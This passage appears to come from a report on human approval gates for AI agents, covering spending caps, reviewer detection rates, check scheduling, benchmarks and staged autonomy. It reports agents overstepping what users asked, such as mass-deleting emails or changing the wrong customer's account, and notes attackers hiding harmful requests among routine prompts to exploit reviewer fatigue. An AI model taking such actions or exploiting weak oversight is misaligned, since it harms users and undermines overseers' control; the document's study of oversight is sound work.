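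Huang and Zhou describe actions that are "individually safe but collectively dangerous", and propose layers of limits on the agent, including caps on its budget and how often it may use a tool. Their paper classifies designs and doesn't measure how well such limits work. To limit payments, the software keeps a running total of what the agent has paid without approval over the past seven days. A new payment waits for approval if it would push that total above a set limit, even if it is under the limit for a single payment. With a weekly limit of €3,000, six payments of €480 bring the total to €2,880, so a seventh of the same size within the same seven days needs the bookkeeper's approval.

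The window should roll forward continuously. If the total resets every Sunday at midnight, the agent can spend €3,000 just before the reset and another €3,000 just after. The total also has to cover all payees and every agent that draws on the account, including payments still in progress. When the limit holds a payment, the bookkeeper should also see the earlier six, because the seventh may look ordinary on its own.

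Cumulative limits also work for things other than money. A cap of twenty deletions an hour would have interrupted the agent in Summer Yue's inbox long before it removed hundreds of emails. In medicine, two products containing paracetamol can each be within the safe dose but exceed it together, so software has to add up each patient's paracetamol across all prescribers.

### What can stand in for approval

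A spending cap limits *L* and needs no reviewer. It depends less on anyone's judgement than the other substitutes do, so it suits large numbers of small purchases. However, it doesn't find errors, and an agent can waste its whole budget without exceeding the cap. Prescriptions and confidential documents may have no equivalent of a small loss that a cap could allow.

The software can also delay an action and let someone cancel it. The agent might queue a payment on Monday, notify the owner, and send it on Tuesday unless she objects. This takes less of her time than an approval, and it suits invoices that aren't due for a week. But if she is on a plane and doesn't see the notice, the payment goes out, whereas an approval requirement would have held it. A delay also slows every action, so it is a bad choice for an urgent drug or a filing due that day.

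Being able to reverse an action also reduces *L* if the firm can rely on the reversal, as with a refund from a long-standing supplier. But the firm still has to pay somebody to look for mistakes afterwards, so some of the cost of review just comes later.

Independent automated checks are the strongest substitute for human approval when software can define the error. Ordinary code can compare an account number with the supplier's record, look for a duplicate invoice, or compare a prescription with the patient's recorded allergies. These checks take a fraction of a second and are as reliable at the end of the day as at the start. The check has to use information that the agent didn't supply. If the agent took the account number from a forged invoice, comparing the payment with that invoice won't reveal the fraud. AWS recommends filtering out policy violations automatically first, so that people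 review only the ambiguous cases. Such a filter can miss a payment that complies with every policy but goes to the wrong supplier.

These checks also reduce the value of the human review that follows. If software catches 80% of the wrong payments in the earlier example, about 0.2% of those that reach the reviewer are wrong, and the threshold rises from $400 to about $2,000, assuming the reviewer still catches half of them. The remaining errors have a matching account number and a plausible amount, so they are probably harder for a person to spot too, which would raise the threshold further.

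## Do reviewers catch the errors in a preview?

Holding a payment for approval makes sense only if the reviewer is reasonably likely to notice an error. In the earlier example, review was worth its cost for losses above $400, assuming the reviewer caught half of the wrong payments. In some experiments, people have caught far fewer. It is much easier to record how often users approve an agent's proposals than how often they catch errors, but the approval rate is very weak evidence of whether they are checking.

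### What an approval rate leaves out

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these prompts. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many users approve them by reflex.

Reviewers may well catch the errors in a preview, but a 97% approval rate doesn't prove it. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 payments and 30 are wrong. A careful bookkeeper who rejects exactly those 30 has an approval rate of 97% and a detection rate of 100%. A bored one who rejects 30 payments at random has the same approval rate, but on average stops about one of the wrong payments, a detection rate of 3%.

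In the notation of the cost rule, where *p* is the share of proposals that are wrong, *d* the detection rate and *f* the chance of stopping a correct proposal,

approval rate = (1 − *p*) × (1 − *f*) + *p* × (1 − *d*).

When *p* is small, *d* hardly affects the approval rate. If 1% of proposals are wrong and the reviewer stops no correct ones, the approval rate is 99% when she catches every error and 100% when she catches none. The rise from 93% to 97% is just as hard to interpret. Users may have become less careful, the agent may have improved, or it may have asked about different things.

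Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them, compared with 3% of permission requests. This suggests that people engage with plans. But a plan contains much more to disagree with than a single command does, and users may reject a plan just to ask for changes.

Users' settings are better evidence that they are tired of the prompts. Sixty-two percent of users have at some point switched off permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts off. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They concluded that repeated approval may reflect fatigue, so software shouldn't treat it as a stable preference for allowing the action.

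To find out whether a reviewer is really checking, a firm has to divide the number of wrong actions she stopped by the number the agent proposed. It can learn the second number by planting errors, or estimate it from errors that come to light later. Using the estimate tends to make her detection rate look too high. Suppose the bookkeeper stops eight wrong payments in a year and suppliers complain about two more. Her detection rate looks like 80%, but if another six went wrong without anyone noticing, it is 50%. Auditing a random sample of approved payments would help find some of those six.

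### What people catch when someone plants an error

Anthropic ran a similar test with 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research vendor, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving the command did no harm. The testers stopped the command 143 times, a detection rate of 13.6%. At that rate, the $400 threshold in the payment example rises to about $1,470.

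Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% once they had seen 50 or more prompts. This looks like habituation, the tendency to respond less to something the more often it appears, though the testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been the fastest clickers from the start. Attackers can exploit habituation by hiding a harmful request among many harmless ones.

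But habituation can't be the main explanation, because the testers missed about 83% of the commands even early on. Automation bias and lack of interest could each account for some of those misses. The testers weren't working on their own code and had little to lose from a bad command. A bookkeeper looking after her own firm's money has more reason to read carefully. Anthropic published the study to justify replacing most of these prompts with an automated reviewer, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

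Detection rates were higher in other, smaller experiments. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people used a coding agent that sometimes produced faulty code which still passed the visible checks. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a technology firm judged answers that Magentic-UI had found on the web. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what they had asked for.

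| Experiment | What people had to catch | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One dangerous command among routine prompts | 13.6% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | A hidden defect in finished code | 39% (28 of 71) |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | A wrong answer to a research task | 54% (13 of 24) |
| Yan | An action beyond the request, with approval of every action | about 60% |

The last two figures are simple calculations from the published results. The experiments differ too much for a strict comparison, and in two of them people reviewed finished work rather than approving actions beforehand. Still, the participants who judged web answers knew judging was their whole job, half of the answers were wrong, and they spent about four minutes on each. A bookkeeper approving payments is closer to Anthropic's testers, since errors are rare and she doesn't know when to expect one.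 Reviewers therefore probably catch fewer errors in everyday approvals than the higher figures suggest.

Asking reviewers whether they are sure doesn't help much in finding the errors they missed. In the coding experiment, participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 defects they missed. The time they spent on each task was more informative. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't, although some of the extra time must have gone into the repair.

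More skilled programmers also did better. Beginners resolved 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, while experience with agents made no measurable difference. This gives some hope for pharmacists, accountants and lawyers, who know their material better than a hired tester does. But there were only seven advanced programmers, and they still missed 43% of the defects. None of these experiments tested clinicians, accountants or lawyers on an agent's proposals, so we can't assume the detection rates apply to a drug order or a court filing.

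### When a wrong plan looks right

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) is the fullest experiment on everyday tasks. It recruited 347 people online to work with a simulated assistant and analysed the results of the 248 who remained after exclusions. The six tasks were exchanging currency, paying a credit card bill, booking a television repair, setting alarms, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan. For each task, the assistant wrote a numbered plan and then turned each main step into a tool call.

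The researchers varied whether participants could edit the plan and whether they reviewed each action, which made four groups of 60 to 64 people. Those who reviewed actions saw each proposed call with its parameters and could let it proceed, send feedback, or specify a different action, so the review step was an approval gate with a preview.

He and colleagues measured whether the final result was correct. They also asked participants whether they trusted the plan, and later the execution, to give the right result. They counted trust as calibrated if a participant trusted a good plan or distrusted a flawed one.

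| What participants controlled | Correct results, all six tasks | Currency exchange | Alarms | Japan trip | Calibrated trust in the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% | 0% | 95% | 6% | 51% |
| Each action | 53% | 0% | 89% | 23% | 50% |
| The plan | 47% | 10% | 75% | 3% | 50% |
| Both | 56% | 13% | 82% | 22% | 50% |

Across all six tasks combined, the differences in correct results were not statistically significant. Some effects on single tasks were significant, but in different directions.

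The plan for the Japan trip was fine, but the assistant often then chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Reviewing each action, as a preview is meant to allow, raised the success rate from 6% to 23%, but more than three-quarters of the trips still went wrong.

The currency task required two transactions, and the plan put both into one step. The software could carry out only one action per step, so it always left one out. Reviewing each action didn't help, because participants couldn't add the missing transaction. Editing the plan did help, but only 10% to 13% of those who could edit it got a correct result. A payment preview has the same weakness, since it doesn't show actions the agent has omitted.

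With the alarms, the original plan was correct, and letting participants edit it lowered the success rate from 95% to 75%. Review can therefore also do harm when reviewers change correct proposals, which a detection rate doesn't measure.

Calibrated trust stayed at about 50% for the plan and about 65% for the execution in every group, whether or not participants were involved. People who edited plans were less confident in them but no better at telling good plans from bad ones.

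In the two groups that couldn't edit, an average of about 13% of participants distrusted the flawed plans and about 13% distrusted the correct ones, so their distrust was no guide to which plans were flawed. He et al. suggest that the plans were too plausible, because even the flawed ones had a clear, logical structure and covered most of the request. One participant wrote that the plans "look nice". Plan quality and calibrated trust were strongly correlated (0.72), but they would also be correlated if people trusted nearly every plan.

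Trusting a flawed plan wasn't always a mistake. The researchers gave the plan for the credit card bill a middling grade, but the assistant still produced the right result from it in 78% of fully automatic runs. Trust in the currency plan was more clearly misplaced. In the two groups that couldn't edit it, 89% and 80% of participants trusted it, and it never produced a correct result. However, its flaw depended on the rule of one action per step, which participants had only just learned in a tutorial.

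The assistant ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is now several generations old. Of 717 runs that started from a top-rated plan, 235 went wrong, and in nearly half of those the model failed to produce a valid action. Current models should fail this way much less often, so the success rates are out of date.

The finding about trust may be less dated, because a stronger model can write an even more convincing plan. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues used runs from GPT-5, and their participants still accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers, in some cases because the steps seemed reasonable. In an earlier test by the same group, the agent had to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. In six of the twelve completed attempts, it couldn't find the youth price and estimated one, and only three of those six participants noticed.

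### Fewer prompts

AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* warns that sending every action to a person produces rubber-stamp approvals. It offers no measurements, but Yan's experiment tested one way to reduce the number of approval prompts.

One group in that experiment was asked to approve each action individually. Another first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9. But the group with rules blocked only about 40% of the actions that went beyond the request, 20 percentage points less than the group that was asked about every action.

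A person had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, so careless "allow" rules don't explain most of them. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which meant the software brought most decisions back to them.

Participants in this group saw fewer prompts but didn't judge them any better. The two designs differed in several ways, so the lower number of prompts may not have caused the weaker protection. The simulated day was also short. Anthropic's testers did worst after 50 prompts, so a cut from 200 a day to 40 might help in a way that a cut from 18 to 11 couldn't. But if fresh testers catch only 17% of dangerous commands, reducing fatigue can't bring detection close to 100%. Saving time is a better reason to cut prompts.

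### Better displays

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared Magentic-UI's usual record of its steps with a new display. The new display listed the task's requirements, marked whether the agent had met each one, stated the agent's assumptions, and linked all of this to the evidence. Participants who correctly spotted a wrong answer took 230 seconds on average with the new display, compared with 271 seconds with the usual record.

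Judging from the detailed figures, participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either display. Overall accuracy rose from 72.9% to 77.1% with the new display only because they rejected two fewer correct answers. When they missed an error, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the old one. With only 12 participants, the study could have missed a real effect on error detection. But the rise in misplaced confidence is a reason to test such a display before relying on it.

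The researchers suspect that the green check marks contributed. They gave one to every requirement the agent claimed to have met. Even when an independent check supplies a line such as "Account matches supplier record", the bookkeeper may read it as approval of the whole payment. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar (2026) found that some software developers treat passing tests as a guarantee that code is correct.

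The kind of context reviewers get also matters. AWS recommends giving them the agent's chain of reasoning. In an earlier study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's process, 52% with a cited summary, and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions. Each display came with different tasks, so the ranking is only suggestive, but it fits the other evidence that a reasonable-looking process makes people less critical. A bookkeeper reviewing a payment would probably get more help from "I assumed the new account number in Tuesday's email is genuine" than from a tidy account of how the agent read the invoice.

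None of these experiments tested simply showing reviewers what had changed, such as the supplier's old and new account numbers side by side. This seems promising for catching erroneous changes, but it wouldn't expose an invoice that was false from the start.

### Planted errors

Planting errors measures the detection rate and may also raise it. In the coding experiment, participants saw how their first three solutions had done before starting three more. They resolved 28% of the hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second. Every participant got this feedback, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

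Any boost in alertness may not last. Participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks came from only six people, and overall, participants did no better on hidden defects after a visible failure than before one. Planting an error every few months would therefore be a weak way to keep a bookkeeper alert, though it could still show how well she is checking.

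Measuring a reviewer's detection rate with planted errors can take months. If a firm plants 40 errors and the bookkeeper catches 20, her true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 65%. A firm that pays 400 invoices a month and plants one error per 100 payments would need ten months to plant those 40. The errors also have to resemble real ones. In the coding experiment, participants resolved 75% of the defects in one task and 8% in another, so a firm that plants only obvious errors will overestimate its reviewers' detection rate. The software must also prevent approved test payments from reaching the bank.

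### A second reviewer

If two people each caught 13.6% of errors independently, together they would catch about 25%. Real reviewers are unlikely to be independent, because both see the same plausible preview and each may assume the other has checked it. None of these experiments tested a second human reviewer.

In Anthropic's data, the automated reviewer let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers stopped only 6 of those. Together, the software and the testers would have caught 89.6% of the dangerous commands, compared with 89.0% for the software alone. This supports the earlier guess that errors which get past an automated check are also harder for people to spot.

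The software did worse in an earlier evaluation, in which Anthropic ran it on 52 real cases where the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. It missed 17% of them. In most of these misses, it identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. Some of the 52 cases were collected because an employee had refused the action, so people who know what they asked for do sometimes stop actions that software would let through. Anthropic cautions that the automated reviewer is no replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

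## What does approval cost in time and completed tasks?

Checking an agent's work takes time, but so does repairing unchecked work. If each step of a ten-step task has a 5% chance of going wrong, the whole task succeeds only about 60% of the time (0.95 to the tenth power). Someone who checks only the result will find something to repair in about four runs out of ten, and if the mistake came at step two, the agent has to redo nearly everything. Checking every step avoids this rework but may take longer than doing the job by hand.

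In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) tried to find the schedule of checks that takes the least time. They first watched eight people use three existing agents for five tasks, including booking travel, turning invoices into a spreadsheet and playing a cooking game. Seven disliked checking only at the end. One also said that if every step needed checking, they would rather do the job themselves.

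Most people looked at the final result (confirmation) and, if it was wrong, read the agent's log from the start until they found the first bad step (diagnosis). They then told the agent what to change (correction) and waited while it repeated everything from that step on (redo). People reached diagnosis in 35 of the 40 runs and correction in 33.

### Where to put the checks

Suppose the user has verified everything up to step *i*, and the next check comes after step *j*. The expected time to finish the task is then

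*T*(*i*, *j*) = *C* + *P* × *V*(*j*) + Σ *F*(*m*) × [*D*(*m*) + *K* + *R*(*m*) + *V*(*m* − 1)],

where the sum covers every step *m* from *i* + 1 to *j*, and

- *C* is the time the user takes to confirm the result at step *j*.
- *P* is the chance that the agent got all the steps since *i* right.
- *V*(*j*) is the expected time from step *j* to the end, with the remaining checks in the best places.
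- *F*(*m*) is the chance that the first error is at step *m*.
- *D*(*m*) is the time to diagnose it, reading forward from step *i* + 1 to step *m*.
- *K* is the time to tell the agent how to correct it.
- *R*(*m*) is the agent's time to redo steps *m* to *j*.
- *V*(*m* − 1) is the expected time from the last good step, since the redone work needs checking too.

A program finds the best schedule by working backwards from the last step, where there is always a check. *K* does not affect the comparison because every error needs correcting no matter when the user finds it.

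For image editing, Zhou and colleagues put the agent's accuracy at 91% per step, confirmation at 10 seconds, and diagnosis and redo at 3 and 10 seconds per step. With a check after four steps, the possibilities are:

| First error | Chance | Diagnosis | Redo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 9.0% | 3 s | 40 s |
| Step 2 | 8.2% | 6 s | 30 s |
| Step 3 | 7.5% | 9 s | 20 s |
| Step 4 | 6.8% | 12 s | 10 s |
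| None | 68.6% | 0 s | 0 s |

Diagnosing and redoing steps takes 10.5 seconds on average, so the first check takes 20.5 seconds including the confirmation. Redone steps can go wrong again, and the extra rounds raise the total to about 27 seconds per stretch of steps. A 12-step task has three stretches, so the total is about 80 seconds, not counting the agent's first run or the time spent explaining corrections.

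The same calculation for other schedules and lower error rates gives these expected times for the 12 steps:

| Check after | 9% errors per step | 5% errors | 1% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 147 s | 135 s | 123 s |
| Every 4 steps | **80 s** | 57 s | 35 s |
| Every 6 steps | 84 s | **55 s** | 27 s |
| The last step only | 116 s | 68 s | **21 s** |

As the agent improves, the best schedule in the table goes from three checks to two and then to one. Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern in a 16-step simulation, where the best schedule kept only the final check at 99% accuracy. Schedules close to the best one take about the same time, so rough estimates of accuracy are good enough. In another simulation, randomly placed checks did almost as well as those placed by the formula, provided there were about the right number of them.

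### The test with 48 people

To test the schedule, Zhou and colleagues had 48 people supervise a simulated agent with fixed speed and errors. The tasks were an 8-step shopping list, a 12-step image edit and a 16-step cooking game. Each person did every task twice with different content, once with the model's intermediate checks and once with a single check at the end. The error came at the same point both times.

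Intermediate checks cut the average task time from 265 to 229 seconds, or 13.54%. The saving was 17% for shopping, 7% for image editing and 16% for the game. With the checks, people finished about 29% faster when the agent went wrong early and about 2% faster when it went wrong in the middle, but 4.5% slower when it went wrong late. Of the 48 participants, 39 (81%) preferred the intermediate checks, and 77% disagreed that the checks disrupted their flow.

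The 13.54% saving applies only to runs that contained an error. Each participant also did one error-free run, but there was no matching run to compare it with. At the accuracy rates in the study, about a third of real runs would have no errors, and extra checks in those runs only add time, so the average saving in everyday use could be smaller. But the study spread its errors fairly evenly over the task, whereas an agent's first error is more likely to come early, when a check saves the most.

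The study also doesn't show that intermediate checks are faster than leaving the agent alone, because its baseline was a person who waited for the agent to finish and then checked and repaired the result. Waiting for the agent took 78% of the average run, while confirmation took 32 seconds and diagnosis took 22. A bookkeeper who can do other work during the run may prefer one longer check at the end, even if the task finishes later.

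The model also assumes that a check always reveals any existing error, which seems optimistic given that Anthropic's testers stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands. Even in the eight-person study, participants failed to identify an existing error in five of the 40 runs. If people miss errors, the formula overstates the value of each check.

For finance, medicine and law, the bigger problem is the redo term. An agent can redo a shopping cart in 20 seconds per item, but it can't redo an irreversible payment or a dose of a drug. A check at the end comes too late for these actions, however accurate the agent is. Zhou and colleagues suggest mandatory checks for high-stakes actions as future work. The furniture maker's agent could use the formula for the repeatable steps in paying an invoice, such as reading it and matching it to the order. The transfer needs its own decision, using the cost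 rule for single actions.

### Help from a person and clicks by the agent

People can also help an agent complete more tasks. Mozannar and colleagues tested this on 162 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that can require web browsing, code and reading files. They used a language model to simulate the user. It gave feedback on the plan, helped when the agent got stuck, and supplied its own answer if the agent had none.

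Working alone, the agent completed 30.3% of the tasks. It completed 51.9% when it could ask a simulated user for help that ran on the same model but had extra information about each task, including a plan written by a person. It completed 42.6% when the simulated user ran on a stronger model but had no extra information. The agent asked for help in only 10% of tasks with the informed user and 4.3% with the user on the stronger model.

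Mozannar and colleagues describe this as an improvement at a fraction of the cost of doing the tasks by hand, but they didn't measure anyone's time. The informed user also supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks, so part of the gain came from a second attempt at the question. More importantly, the experiment tested advice rather than approval. Answering "Where can I find this figure?" gives the agent information it lacked, whereas approving a payment only lets it continue. The result is a good reason to let agents ask questions, but it doesn't show that approval gates raise completion rates.

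Confirmation screens can also slow down the agent itself. In *A Design System for Agent-Friendly Interfaces*, Gao (2026) had agents use versions of the same interface that differed in one design choice. Extra confirmation steps made the tasks take more work to complete. The text gives no figure for the increase, and the agents were small and mid-sized models.

Gao's experiment had no human approver, so the agents answered the confirmation screens themselves. Agents can do the same on real websites, where an "Are you sure?" screen adds a step but no human review. The screen protects a person who clicked by accident but doesn't stop an agent that has already decided to click. Gao didn't measure whether the confirmations prevented any mistakes, so the result isn't evidence against requiring a person's approval before an action.

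### Confirmation in customer service

Customer-service benchmarks come closer to an approval gate because the agent needs the customer's consent. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates service desks for a shop and an airline. The agent talks to a customer played by a language model and changes orders or bookings in a database. The written policy requires the agent to list the details of any change, such as a return or a new flight, and get an explicit "yes" before making it.

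The policy is only text in the agent's instructions, and the benchmark doesn't check whether the agent followed it. The benchmark scores an agent by comparing the final database with the correct one and checking whether the agent told the customer certain facts. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could process a return without asking and still pass. In 2024, GPT-4o completed about 61% of the shop tasks and 35% of the airline tasks. It succeeded in all eight attempts on only about 25% of the shop tasks. These scores are out of date, and they don't measure the effect of requiring approval, because no agent was tested without that rule.

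A customer's "yes" might not prevent some errors that newer models still make. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) added a second, matching customer to τ-bench's data. With the original lookup tool, which hid the second customer, the two newest models tested changed the wrong customer's account. Someone who agrees to "return the water bottle" may have no way of knowing that the agent has opened another person's order. A tool that returned complete results eliminated these wrong-account changes, but about two in five of the completed conversations then leaked the other customer's data.

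*CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) enforces the confirmation in software. Its 120 tasks cover banking, telecommunications, insurance, healthcare, utilities and government benefits. The agent can prepare a draft but has no tool to submit it. Once the simulated customer confirms the required fields, the software submits the draft if those fields still match. This is an approval gate with an unusually good reviewer, because the simulated customer has the correct facts to compare with the draft.

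| Model | Correct outcome | Correct outcome and process |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 77.5% | 21.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 77.5% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 70.8% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3.5 Plus | 70.8% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.2% | 20.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.5% | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 61.7% | 15.0% |

The first column is the completion rate under a real gate. It varied far more between fields than between models, from 94% in banking to 14% in healthcare. The second column is lower because it counts only tasks in which the agent also followed other procedures. For example, when a customer reports an error by phone, the bank may have to tell them that written confirmation is needed and where to send it. A customer can confirm every field of a dispute without being told this. The scores in the second column are rough, since the model that judged them agreed with an expert on only 88% of the conversations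 used to develop it.

Yu and colleagues tested how the gate itself affects task outcomes by comparing GPT-5.4 with and without the power to submit directly. It reached the correct outcome in 67.5% of tasks when it could submit and 64.2% when the software submitted instead, a difference that could easily be chance. This is mildly reassuring about the gate's effect on outcomes, but the comparison reused recorded conversations without rerunning the agent or the customer, so it is weak evidence of how an agent would behave if the gate were removed.

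### Waiting for an answer

In all these experiments, the person or simulated customer answered at once. In an office, the ten-second check may wait an hour while the bookkeeper is at lunch or on the phone.

If each answer takes an hour to arrive, a single check at the end is faster than a check every four steps. In the 12-step task with 9% errors, the agent makes about 1.2 errors on average, counting those in redone work, and each one leads to another check. The user therefore answers about 2.2 requests with a single scheduled check and about 4.2 with a check every four steps, which means waiting about 2.2 or 4.2 hours in total. The two extra hours far outweigh the 36 seconds that more frequent checks save on repairs. Zhou and colleagues likewise found that checks should be further apart when confirmation takes longer. The one-hour wait is an assumption, and a firm would need to measure its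 own.

The average wait can be misleading. If a bookkeeper answers nine requests in five minutes each and the tenth after 15 hours, the average is about an hour and a half, which doesn't describe any of them. The tenth might also be the one with a deadline, such as a 2% discount from the timber supplier for payment by 4 pm. If the agent asks at 3:30 and the bookkeeper gets back at 4:15, the firm loses €96 on a €4,800 invoice even though nobody made a mistake. The share of requests answered before their deadlines is a more useful measure, and software can calculate it from its log of previews and decisions.

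People may also give up. None of these experiments measured how often that happens, and simulated customers have no other demands on their time. Completion rates in τ-bench and CXBench could therefore be too high for real customers, who may leave when the agent asks for the same consent again. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026) treats these repeated requests as a recurring failure. Its software detects when an agent asks for approval the customer has already given, and prompts the agent to carry out the action. This is safe only if the software ties the approval to that exact action.

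### Grouping requests

With asynchronous approval, an agent can work on other tasks while it waits for an answer. If the timber payment is on hold, it can prepare the next invoice, because neither depends on the other. The approach works badly when the next step depends on the answer. An agent that drafts a delivery schedule before the owner approves the order has to throw the schedule away if she refuses.

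Mozannar and colleagues collected reactions from 12 people who each supervised three tasks at once. Several said they would want to run tasks in the background, and one thought that watching the system the whole time defeated the purpose. But when they returned to a task, some found it hard to work out what had happened, so the time each approval takes includes the time to catch up. Half of the participants considered approval unnecessary for adding an item to a shopping cart. Two wanted the agent to ask several questions in one interruption.

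Grouping approvals saves time when switching tasks takes longer than the check. In an invented example, the bookkeeper takes two minutes to stop what she is doing and open the payment screen, and 20 seconds to check a payment. Approving 20 payments would take her about 47 minutes if each one interrupted her separately, but under nine minutes in a single batch. None of these studies measured the saving from batches.

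Approval delays an agent's actions. If a bookkeeper reviews payments once a day, a payment that arrives at a random time waits 12 hours on average, and almost 24 if it just misses the review. This is fine for invoices due next week, but urgent drug orders and filings due that day need a separate route to a reviewer.

Batches could also make rubber-stamping worse. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands after 50 or more prompts. A single "approve all" button would also let the bookkeeper accept payments she hasn't looked at. She should still decide on each payment separately, and if she runs out of time after reviewing twelve, the other eight should stay on hold.

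## When can an agent be allowed to act without a preview?

Approving payments in groups takes less work, but the bookkeeper still has to look at every payment. Staged autonomy removes some of those reviews as the agent builds a good record. Deciding how good the record has to be is difficult, because a few months without a correction are weaker evidence of reliability than most people would guess.

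### Four stages

The furniture maker could move her agent through four stages and write down in advance what would move it up or back.

| Stage | What the agent may do | Evidence needed to move up | What moves it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | Prepare payments that the bookkeeper enters herself | Drafts match what she pays, for all the usual kinds of invoice | (lowest stage) |
| Approve each action | Make a payment once she approves it | A set number of payments without an error, and a measured detection rate | A serious error, or frequent corrections |
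| Approve exceptions | Pay small invoices from known suppliers and ask about the rest | No errors in the payments she reviews or in a random audit of the others | A serious error, too many small ones, or a new model |
| Act, with later sampling | Pay anything within its limits | (highest stage) | The same events, or nobody has time to check the sample |

Drafting is the most laborious stage, but it can produce the least biased evidence. If the bookkeeper prepares each payment before she opens the agent's draft, the draft can't influence her, and any difference between the two is worth investigating. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of agents that maintain computer systems, recommends a similar start, in which the agent investigates live alerts but only people can make changes. It suggests that the first action handed over to the agent be frequent, reversible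 and automatically testable. Paying invoices is frequent, but only partly reversible and only partly testable by automatic means.

In *The Digital Apprentice*, Weber and Taneja (2026) propose a rule for promoting an agent to greater autonomy. Reviewers must have corrected a smaller share of its latest batch of work than of the batch three earlier, the latest share must be below a set limit, and a person must authorise the promotion. Taken literally, the rule would hold back an agent that needed no corrections in either batch, since its share of corrected work can't fall below zero. Weber and Taneja, who work for a company that makes software for controlling agents, also recommend occasionally planting errors to check that reviewers are still paying attention. Their pilot measured the quality of the agent's answers, so it didn't test the promotion rule.

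Other proposals use simpler thresholds. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that work with AI, requires at least three, five and eight work cycles before the first, second and third promotions, along with limits on errors. A minimum time is useful, but a team that handles two payments per cycle would have seen only six by the first promotion. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a practitioner's suggestion that reviewers should have approved about 95% of proposals unchanged before an agent moves up. It points out that 90 approvals out of 100 are much stronger evidence than 9 out of 10, although the percentage is the same. It also advises against promoting an agent if reviewers are approving more proposals unchanged while the firm has to reverse more of them afterwards.

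Demotion should be quicker than promotion. Under *HAIF*, any team member can trigger a demotion without formal approval, and a critical error triggers one at once. So does a shortage of people to check the work, which firms could easily overlook because nothing has visibly gone wrong. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) suggests a waiting period to stop an agent from bouncing between stages. It also counts a change as a promotion if it lets through any consequential request that the old rules would have stopped. Raising the furniture maker's limit from €500 to €2,000 would therefore need its own evidence, even though the agent stays at the same stage.

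### Five roles for the user

The Knight Institute essay *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines its levels by what the user does. It illustrates every level with the same agent model, tools and request, which is for a report on how generative AI has affected the US economy since 2022.

| Level | The user's role | How the agent handles the report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans the work, and the agent suggests searches and summarises on request |
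| 2 | Collaborator | They share out the tasks, and the user can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, and the user gives feedback but can't take over |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only for sign-offs, passwords and help with obstacles it can't resolve |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything, and the user can only read its logs or switch it off |

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's own agents by risk, has adopted these levels. They don't correspond exactly to the four stages. An agent that waits for approval of each action it suggests fits level 1, one that needs approval only for exceptions fits level 4, and one that acts first and has a sample of its actions reviewed later falls somewhere between levels 4 and 5. According to the essay, the risks of level 5 may outweigh the benefits in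 most cases, but there may be tasks where a user's involvement makes the result worse. In a study by He and colleagues, something similar happened when participants edited a correct plan for setting alarms.

The levels describe an agent's autonomy but do not specify what evidence should justify it. The essay's proposal for autonomy certificates partly addresses this. A certificate would state the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. To get one, a developer would submit the working agent to an independent body, such as the UK AI Security Institute, with an "autonomy case", an argument that the agent behaves at that level and no higher. The body would run its own tests before issuing the certificate. A new tool or environment could invalidate the certificate, and the developer would then have to renew it, perhaps by a faster route if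 the change was minor.

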